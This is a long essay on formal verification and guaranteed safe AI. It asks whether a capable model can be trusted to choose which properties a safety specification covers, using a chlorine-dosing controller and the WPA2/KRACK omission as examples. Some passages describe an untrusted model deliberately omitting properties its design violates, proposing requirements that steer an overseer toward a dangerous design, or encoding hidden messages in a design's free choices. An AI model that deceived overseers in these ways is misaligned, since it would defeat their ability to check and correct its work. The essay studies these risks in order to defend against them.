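# Letting capable AI models choose which properties a specification must cover

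## What an overseer checks, and what the list of properties leaves unchecked

Formal verification means proving, with a computer's help, that a program or other design has a precisely stated property. It interests people who think about supervising advanced AI because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A model might search for a long time to find a design with a proof, but a short program can then check each step of the proof, and the person relying on the result has to trust only that program. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the length of such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

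A weak overseer, meaning a person or model less capable than the model whose work it must approve, can get real assurance about work it could never have produced. Suppose a strong model designs a controller that doses chlorine into a town's water supply. It also delivers a list of twelve properties that such a controller ought to have, with proofs that the design has all twelve. The overseer runs the checker and every proof passes. The overseer now has what may be very strong evidence that the controller has those twelve properties. The checks don't show whether a safe controller needs a thirteenth, and so far only the strong model has considered that question.

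### The terms

A property is a statement that must always, or never, be true of a system's behaviour. The specification is the set of properties, and the verifier is the program or procedure that checks the system against them. Most properties people care about concern what happens outside the machine, so the verifier usually also needs a world model, which is a formal description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For example, a proof that chlorine at the tap never exceeds the legal limit covers the pipes and flow rates only as the world model describes them. The lister is whoever proposes the properties, and an omission is a safety-relevant property that the specification lacks.

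Omitting a property is one of several ways such a scheme can fail. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, describes four levels (properties, specification, implementation and reality) with a troublesome gap between each and the next. He objects that guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, moves the problem elsewhere, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. That seems right, but his four levels start from properties that somebody has already chosen, and an omission happens earlier, while the properties are being chosen.

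In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects all incorrect ones. An overseer is likely to hear about an unsound specification, because sooner or later a good design fails the check and somebody complains. If the specification is incomplete, a bad design can pass the check, and the overseer may see no sign of a problem for a while.

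The literature also uses "sound" and "complete" in other senses. Logicians call a proof system sound when it proves only true statements, and complete when it proves all of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for models that write specifications, swaps Lahiri's two senses, so "soundness" there means rejecting wrong cases. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the "soundness" of a sorting function to mean that the function really sorts. Dalrymple and colleagues apply "sound" to world models that correctly abstract from physical law, and to upper bounds that the true probability of failure never exceeds. A claim that an AI system comes with a "sound" guarantee can therefore be accurate without showing that the list of properties was any good.

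### Three sets

Let D be the set of behaviours the design can produce, as far as the world model describes them, S the set the specification allows, and A the set that is acceptable.

The verifier establishes that D lies inside S:

D ⊆ S

Safety requires something else, that D lies inside A:

D ⊆ A

The first statement gives the second if S lies inside A, because then D ⊆ S ⊆ A. But S ⊆ A is just the claim that the specification is complete, and the verifier never checks it. It can't, since nobody has given it A. (Soundness is the reverse inclusion, A ⊆ S.)

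S is the set of behaviours that every property on the list allows. Adding a property can shrink S but never enlarge it, so a longer list never weakens the guarantee, though it may exclude good designs. If the list omits a necessary property, S includes behaviours outside A, which the specification permits even though they are unacceptable.

A design need not fall in that region, and if D is inside A anyway, the omission does no harm. A defender of model-written lists could fairly say that this will often be the case, because most competent engineers build things with many good properties that nobody wrote down. I expect this defence to weaken as the search for designs gets stronger. Good properties usually make a design more expensive, slower or less convenient, and a search that scores designs only on price and on passing the check will tend to drop whatever the check doesn't cover. The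 *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, warns more generally that even subtle mis-specification can give unacceptable results when a system optimises rigidly for the literal specification.

A model can also make the check pass without any engineering, by writing the design first and then reading the properties off it. The proof will always succeed, because every design satisfies an exact description of itself. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, uses only two sets, the program's behaviours and the specification's, and calls a specification complete when it admits nothing that the program can't do. This is a reasonable aim for describing existing code, but it would be useless to an overseer, because when a specification fits the design perfectly, S equals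 D and the check passes however dangerous the design is.

### Sorting a list

The usual teaching example is a program that sorts numbers. Suppose its specification contains only one property, that the output is in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list has this property, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. So does a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. In both cases, the proof that the program meets the specification is valid, and D is inside S but well outside A.

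Adding a second property, that the output has the same elements as the input, closes the gap if the wording accounts for repeated elements. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3, every number in either list occurs in the other, but one of the threes is missing. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* notes that matching membership is enough only when the list has no repeated elements. Its formal definition requires that, for every input list, the output be a permutation of the input and in order.

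For plain numbers, these two clauses allow exactly one output per input, so the specification is complete with respect to outputs. It still allows a program that takes a century to finish or sends a copy of the list to a stranger. Whether that makes the specification incomplete depends on what counts as acceptable, and examining the proof can't settle that.

Beginners are not the only people who leave such holes. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met them. They inspected by hand five random successes for each combination of programming language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the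 models gave trivial solutions that did satisfy it. Some of the weak specifications came from lossy translation by a language model, and others from people who had failed to capture their own description of the task. The sample is small and the programs are short, so I wouldn't apply the 9% figure to larger programs. But these programs had all been verified, and a language model had already screened the translated specifications for trivialised conditions.

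### Why a high hit rate is not enough

A lister that finds 98% of the relevant properties can still often produce an incomplete list. Suppose a design has 20 relevant properties and the lister misses each one independently with probability 2%. The chance that the list contains all of them is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%, so about 33% of lists lack at least one. With 100 relevant properties, about 87% of lists are incomplete. To keep that figure below 5%, the lister would have to miss each property no more than about once in 2,000 times.

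Assuming that misses are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is almost certainly false. A lister that has never encountered a class of failure will miss every property in that class. A 2% miss rate per property is compatible with very different shares of incomplete lists. If all 20 properties always go missing together, only 2% of lists are incomplete, but those lists are empty. If no two ever go missing together, 40% of lists are missing exactly one property. For 100 properties, the share of incomplete lists could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. It would help to know how the misses cluster, but an average hit rate doesn't measure that.

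Even the hit rate is hard to measure, because it requires a full list of properties to compare against. Such lists exist for textbook problems and for systems with a long history of accidents. With a new design, an overseer who sees nineteen properties cannot tell whether a twentieth is missing.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two jobs verification and validation. Song and colleagues define verification as giving justification or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). They describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. They offer no such guarantee for validation, but propose a research agenda that includes deliberately attacking specifications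 to find loopholes that appear only in unusual conditions.

According to the textbook chapter *Insertion Sort*, validation can't formally prove that a specification is the right one, because the real requirement is informal and exists in somebody's mind. The chapter suggests stating the specification in two different ways and proving that the two agree. This catches wording mistakes, but not a property that the lister left out of both versions.

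*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) explains that completeness is harder to test than soundness because one has to show that the specification rejects every unintended output, and there are unboundedly many outputs. The paper's method assumes that each input has a single correct output, then searches for a second one that the specification also accepts. This works well for sorting, but the chlorine controller has many acceptable ways to run, so a second permitted behaviour would not show that its specification is incomplete.

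The remaining option is to ask the people whose needs are at stake. Lahiri holds that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, and reports on a tool, TiCoder, that shows programmers concrete cases and asks whether each result is what they meant. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. I find this encouraging for ordinary programming, where the user is the authority on what the program should do. The overseer of the water controller is in a worse position. She knows that she wants nobody poisoned, but she turned to the stronger model because she doesn't know which behaviours of pumps and sensors lead to poisoning.

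An outside standard helps a good deal in checking a specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote a large collection of security software with machine-checked proofs, and it names a specification that doesn't match its standard as the largest remaining risk. One such mismatch caused a defect in an encoder for FrodoKEM, a scheme for agreeing on secret keys. Published test data, tests against other implementations and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proofs had missed. All three depend on a separate written account of what the software was supposed to do.

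### Why a property goes missing

Suppose the list for the water controller lacks this property: if the flow sensor freezes, the pump must not keep dosing at the last rate it read. This might have happened in three quite different ways.

The lister may omit the property because nothing in its training connects frozen sensors with overdosing. In that case, rewording the request would not bring it out, but a better-informed or different lister would help.

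The lister may instead know that sensors freeze but judge the property irrelevant, perhaps because it wrongly assumes the town has a backup sensor. In this case the overseer can ask which properties the lister considered and dropped, and why. She may well see that the reason is wrong, even though she would never have thought of the hazard herself.

The model that lists the properties may also withhold one because the design violates it and the proof would fail. This doesn't require an elaborate plan. If the model's training rewarded passing proofs, it was under some pressure to list what it can prove. Asking the model which properties it dropped is little help in this case, because it can leave the same property out of that answer too.

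Song and colleagues make a related distinction between dishonesty, where a system states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. They add that researchers can sometimes find out what a model assesses as true by studying its internals, and that where they can't, honesty has no operational definition. Omissions are even harder to diagnose, because every statement on the water controller's list is true and comes with a proof. There is no false sentence to examine, and the list looks the same whichever of the three causes produced it.

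### Four questions

Arguments about whether to trust a model with the list tend to go better with a case on the table, and four questions bring out what matters in each:

- Who chose the properties?
- What did they leave out?
- How did the omission come to light?
- Could the overseer have noticed it from the list alone?

Lahiri discusses a specification for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 chose the properties, requiring that everything in the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. It left out the converse, that everything the arrays share must occur in the result, so an empty list passes. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) shows the consequence on a verified program for the same task. When one block of code is deleted, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. Automated testing of whether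 specifications reject deliberately altered outputs revealed the omission in GPT-4's specification.

Expert reviewers had read that specification and labelled it "strong", even though it used "implies" where it should have used "if and only if". The specification was only two lines long, and all of the reviewers understood the task.

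## WPA2: a Wi-Fi protocol proved secure and later broken

WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2) is a protocol for encrypting the traffic between a device and a wireless router. It is part of the IEEE 802.11 standard, and papers often call it 802.11i. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, note that when traffic has no other layer of encryption, WPA2 is the only defence against anyone within radio range.

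In 2005 researchers at Stanford published a formal proof that WPA2's central exchange of messages was secure. In 2017 two researchers in Belgium showed that an attacker could decrypt WPA2 traffic without learning the password or the key. Even so, the proof seems to have been correct. Experts in protocol analysis chose which properties it covered without help from AI, and they had no evident motive to leave one out.

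### The handshake and the counter

A laptop and a router that share a Wi-Fi password don't encrypt their traffic with the password itself. Each time the laptop joins the network, the two devices work out a fresh session key through four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

1. The router sends the laptop a random number.
2. The laptop picks its own random number, computes the session key, and sends its number along with a code that only a holder of the key could have produced.
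3. The router computes the same key and checks the code. It then sends the group key, which protects broadcasts to every device on the network, in encrypted form and with a code of its own.
4. The laptop confirms that it has received message 3.

The session key never travels over the air. Both devices compute it from the two random numbers and a master key that they already hold (on a home network, the master key comes from the password):

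session key = KDF(master key, router's number, laptop's number)

KDF stands for key derivation function.

The standard distinguishes deriving a key from installing it, which makes the key ready to use. A laptop that has only derived the session key knows it but doesn't yet encrypt anything with it. The laptop installs the key after message 3, and the router installs it after message 4.

Installing the key also sets a packet counter to zero. The laptop raises this counter by one for every packet it encrypts, so that no two packets use the same value. Cryptographers call such a value a nonce, short for "number used once". From a key k and a counter value n, the cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits, F(k, n), and combines it with the message m by the exclusive-or operation:

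c = m ⊕ F(k, n)

If the laptop encrypts two messages with the same k and the same n, the stream cancels out when an eavesdropper combines the results:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The encryption is safe only if the counter never repeats under one key. If two messages share a key and counter value, anyone who knows or can guess one message can read the other.

### What the 2005 proof covered

In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved each part of the protocol correct separately and then combined the results, using Protocol Composition Logic, a system designed for this kind of proof. The group behind the logic summarizes the properties proved for 802.11i as authentication and secrecy on its web page, *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)* (Stanford Security Lab). Authentication means that each device can be sure it has completed the handshake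 with the other, and secrecy means that no outsider learns the session key. These results hold even against an attacker who tampers with messages and replays them.

The proof used a symbolic model, which represented messages as algebraic expressions instead of strings of bits. The model also treated each part of the protocol as a fixed sequence of steps, with every message sent and received in order. Mitchell (2006), who co-wrote the proof, stated in lecture slides that such a proof excludes only attacks that use the capabilities the model gives the attacker.

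Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the counter never repeats. In a companion analysis of the whole standard, *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, He and Mitchell (2005) concluded that it appeared to provide effective confidentiality under their threat model when used with CCMP, one of its encryption protocols. According to the Stanford group, its work on 802.11i also uncovered serious vulnerabilities, and the standards body adopted the suggested fixes.

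### What went wrong in 2017

Radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router that receives no confirmation sends message 3 again. A laptop that followed the standard reinstalled the same key when it received the second copy. This reset its packet counter to zero, so it encrypted new packets with counter values it had already used. Background noise can cause this, but an attacker can also trigger it deliberately by interfering with delivery. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven reported the problem in 2017 as KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack.

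The attack doesn't reveal the session key, and it doesn't let the attacker pose as either device during the handshake. Authentication and secrecy, as the 2005 proof defined them, both survive. The proof simply didn't cover when a device installs the key, or how often. The missing property fits in one sentence:

*A device never installs the same session key more than once.*

In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues ask whether, in KRACK and similar attacks, the implementation violates a required property or the required properties are insufficient. For a device that followed the standard, the required properties seem to have been insufficient.

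Some devices had a worse flaw than the one in the standard. On Android 6, a repeated message 3 made the phone install an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggested erasing the key from memory after its first use. The negotiated key was still secret, but the phone was no longer using it. This violates another property missing from the list, that a device encrypts with the key it negotiated.

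The discovery came from reading code, not from the proof or its list of properties. Vanhoef says he was rereading code from the operating system OpenBSD to put off the last edits to another paper. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice. He made a note and returned to the question a few weeks later.

### Could an overseer have seen the gap?

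The omission lasted almost twelve years, from the proof's publication in November 2005 to the announcement of KRACK in October 2017. Someone who read only "authentication, secrecy" would have had little reason to object, since those are the two properties people normally want from a key exchange.

An overseer who also had the encryption proof could have seen that it assumes the counter never repeats, asked which other proof establishes this, and found that none did. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, similarly says that researchers had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. Green thinks the combination is hard to analyse, and he also blames a standards process that keeps documents away from outside researchers. A commenter under the post disagrees about the difficulty,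 and argues that a proof would have been easy, and would have exposed the bug, if the standards body had insisted on one.

The researchers probably knew that devices install keys. *Analysis of 4-way handshake protocol in IEEE 802.11i* (He, 2004), a set of slides from the year before the proof, marks the installation steps in a diagram of the handshake. The most likely explanation for the omission is that installation looked like a detail of the device rather than part of the protocol. If so, asking the researchers what they had left out of the model and why might have helped an overseer find the gap.

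But adding the missing sentence to the 2005 list would probably not have been enough. In a straight-line model, message 3 arrives once per handshake, so the laptop installs each key once. The new property could have been proved in that model while real laptops went on reinstalling keys. Something similar did happen with another property. Cremers and colleagues point out that the 2005 work states that the sequence number attached to the group key only ever increases, but devices that comply with the standard can violate this. So although KRACK did not violate the two headline properties, not everything in the 2005 analysis was true of real devices.

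### Repairing the protocol

Experts had trouble enforcing the missing property even after it was public. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), they bypassed both. One attack used a power-saving feature that lets a laptop skip group-key updates while it sleeps and gives it the current group key when it wakes. The feature had looked irrelevant to security, but it gave a device another chance to install a key it already had. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for formal modelling of the standard.

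Cremers and colleagues modeled WPA2 in 2020 using Tamarin, an automated prover. Their model has seven types of interacting state machine, which cover the four-way handshake, the handshake that distributes group keys, and sleep mode. In the model, a laptop can receive message 3 again after it has installed the key, and any number of devices can run any number of sessions.

They also dropped the usual assumption that encryption is perfect. In their model, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value learns the key. Real attackers often gain less, so a proof against the modelled attacker is stronger than necessary.

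The analysis took about 70 lemmas, or intermediate results. Tamarin proved nearly all of them automatically in about two hours, and spent most of that time on two lemmas stating that the devices never reuse a counter value. With two repairs in place, the four main properties hold:

- the master key stays secret
- the session key stays secret
- group keys stay secret
- the four-way handshake authenticates both devices

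The first repair forbids a device from resetting the counter of a key it is using. The second makes a laptop delete its group key before going to sleep. Without the first repair, the prover can no longer prove that the session key is secret, because the model includes the KRACK attacks.

This list is very similar to the one from 2005. Both include "the session key stays secret", but the property excludes KRACK only in the later model, where reusing a counter value reveals the key. An overseer who compared the two lists in plain English would have missed the most important difference between the analyses. To find it, she would also have had to read the world models, including what each one lets an attacker do.

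The model behind the 2020 result assumes that a device sends messages in the order they were queued, and that a single session never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake at the same time. It leaves out side channels (leaks through things like timing), the rest of the 802.11 standard and mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, called Kr00k, caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep transmitting after a device had disconnected.

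The four properties also have a known gap. If a laptop reinstalls a group key, an attacker may be able to replay old broadcast messages to it without violating any of the properties. Cremers and colleagues neither proved such a replay impossible nor found one in their model. They disclose this, which lets an overseer take the gap into account.

### Would a model have listed the property?

Asking a current language model which properties WPA2 needs would reveal little about its ability to spot omissions. Newspapers around the world covered KRACK, and papers, patches and blog posts have explained it for years, so a model that names key reinstallation may only be repeating its training data. Failure would be more informative, because a model that misses a famous property covered in its training data is unlikely to do better with an obscure one.

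Remembering old failures is still useful. Human experts rely on it too, and a model that checks every new protocol for repeated counters would catch flaws much like the one KRACK exploited. But an overseer also needs to know how well the model does when nobody has published the answer, and every way of testing that has drawbacks.

An overseer could train a model only on text written before 2017 and then show it the WPA2 standard. Researchers already knew by then that WPA2 relied on counters and that repeating them was dangerous. The new observation was that reinstalling a key resets its counter. If the model made this connection, that would be evidence of foresight, but only in one case. A model trained on less text might also be weaker than the one the overseer wants to use.

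It would be easier to disguise WPA2 by renaming its parts and reordering some of its messages. If a model lists the property for the original but not for the disguised version, it was probably relying on memory. If it lists the property for both, it may still have recognized WPA2 despite the changes.

Testers could instead write new protocols and plant flaws in them. That solves the memory problem, but people can only plant flaws they have thought of. The test would then measure whether the model knows what its testers know, even though the reason to ask a stronger model is that it might know more. Small invented protocols would also lack the kind of interaction that made WPA2 vulnerable, since the WPA2 standard is more than 3,000 pages long.

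A prover could do part of the grading. Testers would remove a protective step from a protocol and check whether any property on the AI model's list now fails, much as Cremers and colleagues removed the repairs and saw secrecy fail. This is the protocol equivalent of altering a program's output to see whether its specification rejects it. The score would depend heavily on the world model, though. An AI model could list "no outsider can read the traffic", which covers KRACK in plain English, and the property would still pass in a world model that leaves out repeated messages and counters. A fair test would therefore ask the AI model what the world model must contain, as well as which properties to prove.

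Sample size limits all of these tests. Suppose testers collect 20 omissions that the model can't have read about, and it names all 20. If the cases are independent and representative, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 14%. A design with 100 properties required a miss rate of 1 in 2,000. To establish that rate with the same confidence, the model would have to name about 6,000 unseen omissions without a miss. Testers need far fewer cases to show that a model falls short, because one that missed only 1 in 2,000 would have about a 1% chance of missing even one of the 20.

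## Guaranteed safe AI: who writes the safety specification

In both analyses of WPA2, people chose the properties and built the models used to prove them. Guaranteed safe AI would give AI systems a large part in both jobs. Dalrymple set out the framework in May 2024 with colleagues including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

Guaranteed safe AI aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The system proposes a design or an action rather than acting on the world directly. It includes a proof that the proposal meets a safety specification, and a gatekeeper blocks any proposal whose proof fails.

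Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model so that the specification can limit outcomes, such as how much chlorine reaches a tap, rather than only relating the controller's inputs to its outputs. They think AI systems will probably have to generate this model.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" leaves open whether people write the specification by hand, a learning algorithm generates it, or an AI system writes it. Its examples mostly restrict the AI system itself: it should not communicate outside certain channels, copy itself to other computers, change its own source code or obtain certain kinds of information. Most overseers could come up with these restrictions, but they would have more trouble listing the properties that a specification for the pumps must cover.

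The verifier can prove that the specification holds, or prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. A weaker option is to prove that the system will come closer to satisfying the specification as it gets more data or computing power. Some critics have nevertheless read the framework as promising zero failures in the physical world. Martinez Suñe, replying to one of them, points out that the specification may itself concern probabilities of harm, so the guarantee can allow a probability of harm greater than zero.

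### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0 (no safety specification) to 7. At level 5, AI systems synthesise the parts of the specification and people audit every one. At level 6, people write a comprehensive specification by hand. Level 7 is an ideal: a specification that captures everything people might want in every context.

At Level 7, the set of behaviours the specification allows (S) would equal the set of acceptable behaviours (A). Safety only requires S to lie inside A, which a crude specification can achieve by forbidding a great deal.

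An overseer at level 5 could do her job perfectly and still approve an incomplete specification. She checks whether each part is right, for instance whether the chlorine limit matches the law, but this doesn't reveal missing properties. To notice that nothing covers a frozen flow sensor, she would have to work out for herself what a water plant needs, which is close to level 6 work.

At Level 6, people write the list of properties, so the model can't leave out a property that its own design violates. But a hand-written list may not be "comprehensive". The Stanford researchers wrote their properties for WPA2 by hand, and nobody noticed the gap in their list for almost twelve years. If the model knows more than people do about how pumps fail, a hand-written list could well be less complete than the model's.

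Dalrymple and colleagues also describe ways for people and AI systems to share the work. They want AI to suggest and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two candidate specifications lead to different verdicts.

It is safer for the overseer to keep her own list of properties and accept only additions from the model, which then can't talk her into a more permissive specification. Letting the model reword or merge her properties is riskier, because a small change of wording can let bad behaviour back in. For example, GPT-4's specification for finding the common elements of two arrays was wrong because of a single "implies".

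Even letting a model add properties to a specification carries some risk. Suppose a hundred plant designs meet the overseer's list, and one of them is dangerous in a way the list misses. If the model favours that design, it can suggest extra properties that sound sensible but that the other ninety-nine happen to fail, leaving only the dangerous one. The overseer can partly guard against this by asking which designs each new property excludes, as well as whether the property sounds desirable.

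### Where the risk ends up

The case for the framework depends on proofs taking little effort to check. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-authored it, argue that people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, not the design, the proof, or the AI system that produced them.

If so, a completely untrusted model can search for designs, because a design that violates the specification will fail the check whatever the model's motives. The world model and the specification still need to be trusted. Hatfield-Dodds therefore objects that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it.

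Moving the problem from checking a design to checking its specification can help a lot, because a specification is usually much shorter and people can read it, argue about it and correct it over the years. An overseer who understands water treatment is better off judging a page of properties than a million lines of control software.

The move helps much less if the overseer can't judge the specification either. She may then ask the same model to write it. The arrangement would look rigorous, but its guarantee would depend on the model's good faith and knowledge in writing the specification, the one step where nobody can test them.

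A little probability makes the gap easier to see. Let H be the event that somebody comes to serious harm, V the event that the system violates its specification, and W the event that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

P(H) ≤ P(V and not W) + P(W) + P(H and not V)

The proof limits only P(V and not W), the chance that a violation occurs and the world model is correct. P(W) is the chance that the world model is wrong. P(H and not V) is the chance of harm that violates no property on the list, which is the risk from leaving properties out.

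Supporters of the framework have mentioned one catastrophe per thousand years as a tolerable level of risk. Suppose a proof establishes that level for a chemical plant, so the proved term is at most 0.001 a year, and suppose the world model is right. If a failure that nobody listed causes a catastrophe once every 50 years on average, the total can be as high as 0.021 a year, or about one catastrophe every 48 years. A better proof that lowered the proved term to one in a million a year would improve this only to about one every 50 years.

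Martinez Suñe is right that the framework offers bounds on probability rather than absolute guarantees, but either kind of guarantee covers only the harms in the specification. An overseer who reads "at most one in a thousand" as the probability of harm in general has misread it, and the certificate's wording may well encourage that mistake.

### Whether AI help will come in time

Critics also argue that modelling and specification have always been the hardest parts of the job. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool, PropCheck, to show that the software on the Perseverance lander would not fail because of internal bugs. They did not try to prove that the lander would reach the surface of Mars intact, which would have required formal models of the atmosphere, the parachute and the ground.

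Supporters answer that AI systems will greatly reduce the work of formal modelling, as coding assistants have done for programming. Critics worry that this help may not come before the danger does, because an AI system that could write a trustworthy model of pumps, people and disease might be the kind of system that the framework is supposed to contain.

This looks too pessimistic about modelling in general, but more plausible about omitted properties. Much of the modelling work is tedious rather than deep, and an AI model of modest ability can translate a plant's engineering drawings into equations for experts to check. A proof checker can immediately verify whether a theorem-proving model's proof works, so developers can train that skill on millions of examples. No such checker exists for finding missing properties. Progress on proofs is therefore weak evidence of progress on listing the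 properties a specification must cover, and models could remain mediocre at listing them for quite some time after becoming superb at proving theorems.

### Harms by routes nobody considered

A specification that blocks every route to harm its writers have thought of may still leave others open. The framework tries to address this by specifying outcomes instead of routes.

The property "Chlorine at the tap never exceeds the legal limit" covers every route to an overdose in the world model, including routes nobody had in mind when writing it, whereas "The pump must stop if the flow sensor freezes" covers only one. With the first property, whoever writes the specification doesn't need to know how sensors fail.

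The world model does need to allow for it, and the framework has a useful technique for this. Supporters want world models that are sound over-approximations, meaning that they include everything the real system can do and possibly some things it can't. Such a model can leave a quantity open, for example by stating only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the real temperature does stay below 50, a proof based on this model holds for the real system too.

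For the water plant, the modeller could let the flow sensor return any reading. The proof must then cover a frozen sensor and every other kind of faulty reading, even if nobody involved knows that sensors can freeze. This is an advantage over a list of known failures, because the proof can cover faults that nobody knew to list.

With this technique, though, perhaps no useful controller can pass the check if there is only one sensor and it is completely unreliable, since it might report a strong flow while the water stands still. The engineers would add a second sensor, and the modeller would assume that at least one of the two works at any time. That assumption could omit events that disable both sensors at once, such as a lightning strike or the failure of a shared power supply.

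A property defined by an outcome can also miss some harms. If a driver delivers acid into the plant's hypochlorite tank, the mixture gives off chlorine gas, which could kill people at the plant while the water at every tap stays within the limit. A broader property, such as "nobody comes to harm", would cover those deaths, but the world model would then have to describe lungs, deliveries and the layout of the building.

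Specifying outcomes therefore moves much of what has to be right from the specification to the world model. The same was true of WPA2, where "the session key stays secret" ruled out KRACK only in a model in which repeating a counter reveals the key. An overseer has at least as much reason to question the world model as the list of properties. If an AI system has generated the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, she still has to question it even when she writes the properties herself.

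As an additional safeguard, a monitor can compare measurements from the running system with the range that the world model predicts, and hand control to something safer when a measurement falls outside that range. This would catch many wrong assumptions about flow and pressure. It wouldn't detect gas in a room with no gas sensor, and somebody has to decide where to put the sensors.

### Asking for less

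Supporters propose to define, for each application, the states that the system must never enter, and to handle performance separately. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, because the system must reach its goal while avoiding the forbidden states. Supporters don't expect to formalise everything that people value. They hope that people can formalise safety separately from the rest of what they want, which is called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden).

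If only catastrophes are unacceptable, the set A of acceptable behaviours is much larger, and it is easier to keep S inside it. A specification must prevent mass poisoning, but it doesn't need to settle whether the water tastes good, and it can be crude enough to rule out many harmless designs as well.

That makes the overseer's task smaller, but it doesn't tell her which states of the plant lead to poisoning.

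One suggestion is to keep specifications manageable by choosing narrow physical tasks. For example, robots could install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing buildings, and could talk to people only by following a tightly structured script. The script is there because people want conversations to be able to change their minds but don't want to be manipulated, and nobody knows how to write that distinction as a formal property. Supporters accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommend it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

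This restriction is sensible and answers a good part of the objection, but it doesn't address harm that appears long after the system has acted. Supporters also suggest that guarantees could cover short periods, after which the system shuts down unless it passes a new check. This works reasonably well for a controller, because stopping the controller stops its influence. But a solar panel installed by a robot stays on the roof after the robot shuts down, and a poor electrical connection could start a fire ten years after a guarantee covering the week of installation had expired.

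Sceptics argue that a system able to help in ways nobody considered can probably also do harm in such ways. A specification tight enough to exclude the harm will tend to exclude the help, and in the worst case the only permitted action is to do nothing. Supporters regard this paralysis as the most likely way for the approach to fail, and they prefer it to the alternatives.

The trade-off seems fairly mild for the water plant. A clever controller could save a lot of chlorine by anticipating demand, without doing anything that would surprise an engineer. The trade-off is more severe in areas such as drug design, where much of a strong model's value would come from ideas people hadn't had.

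### Designs that carry hidden choices

An untrusted model might also hide something in a design that passes the check. The specification leaves many details open, such as the order of the parts or the last digits of a measurement, and the model could use them to encode a message or prepare a later attack. One proposed defence is to require a proof that no other design meets the requirements. The model can then either deliver that design or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

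Most engineering problems have many acceptable answers. If a million designs would do, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Supporters accept that in practice one might limit the number of bits instead of requiring a unique answer.

The defence works only if the model has no influence over the requirements. A model that also writes the specification can choose a design first and then write requirements that only this design satisfies. The proof of uniqueness will be valid, but the model will still have chosen the design, through a list of requirements that the overseer can't judge.

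A specification can be incomplete even if only one design satisfies it. If the requirement is "the cheapest controller that satisfies these twelve properties", exactly one controller may qualify, and it may be the cheapest because it lacks a protection that none of the twelve properties requires.

### A backup controller

Some supporters think the overseer can avoid specifying safety in full. In a black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, conservative controller stands by as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the system will remain in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe in every respect.

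Before each step, the verifier only needs to check about two steps ahead. If the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. The advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because nobody has to prove anything about its long-run behaviour.

This is probably the best of the replies for physical plants. It replaces a long list of properties with one question, whether the backup controller can still recover the plant, and people can study a simple backup controller more thoroughly than a complex one.

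This approach still requires some of the same knowledge when applied to the chlorine controller. Stopping the pump, the obvious backup, is also hazardous if it lasts too long, because water without chlorine can carry dangerous microbes. Water that has already left the plant cannot be recalled, so the recoverable region ends earlier than the tank readings suggest. If the flow sensor has frozen, the verifier may conclude that recovery is possible when it no longer is. Whoever defines recovery must account for all of this, but it is a substantial gain that they need to do so only once, for one simple machine.

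### Human auditing and narrow assistants

In methods such as Constitutional AI, developers train a model on principles written in ordinary language, and it is hard to tell how those principles will affect its behaviour. A formal specification is explicit, and supporters stress that many people can audit it, propose changes and track versions, much as programmers do with code.

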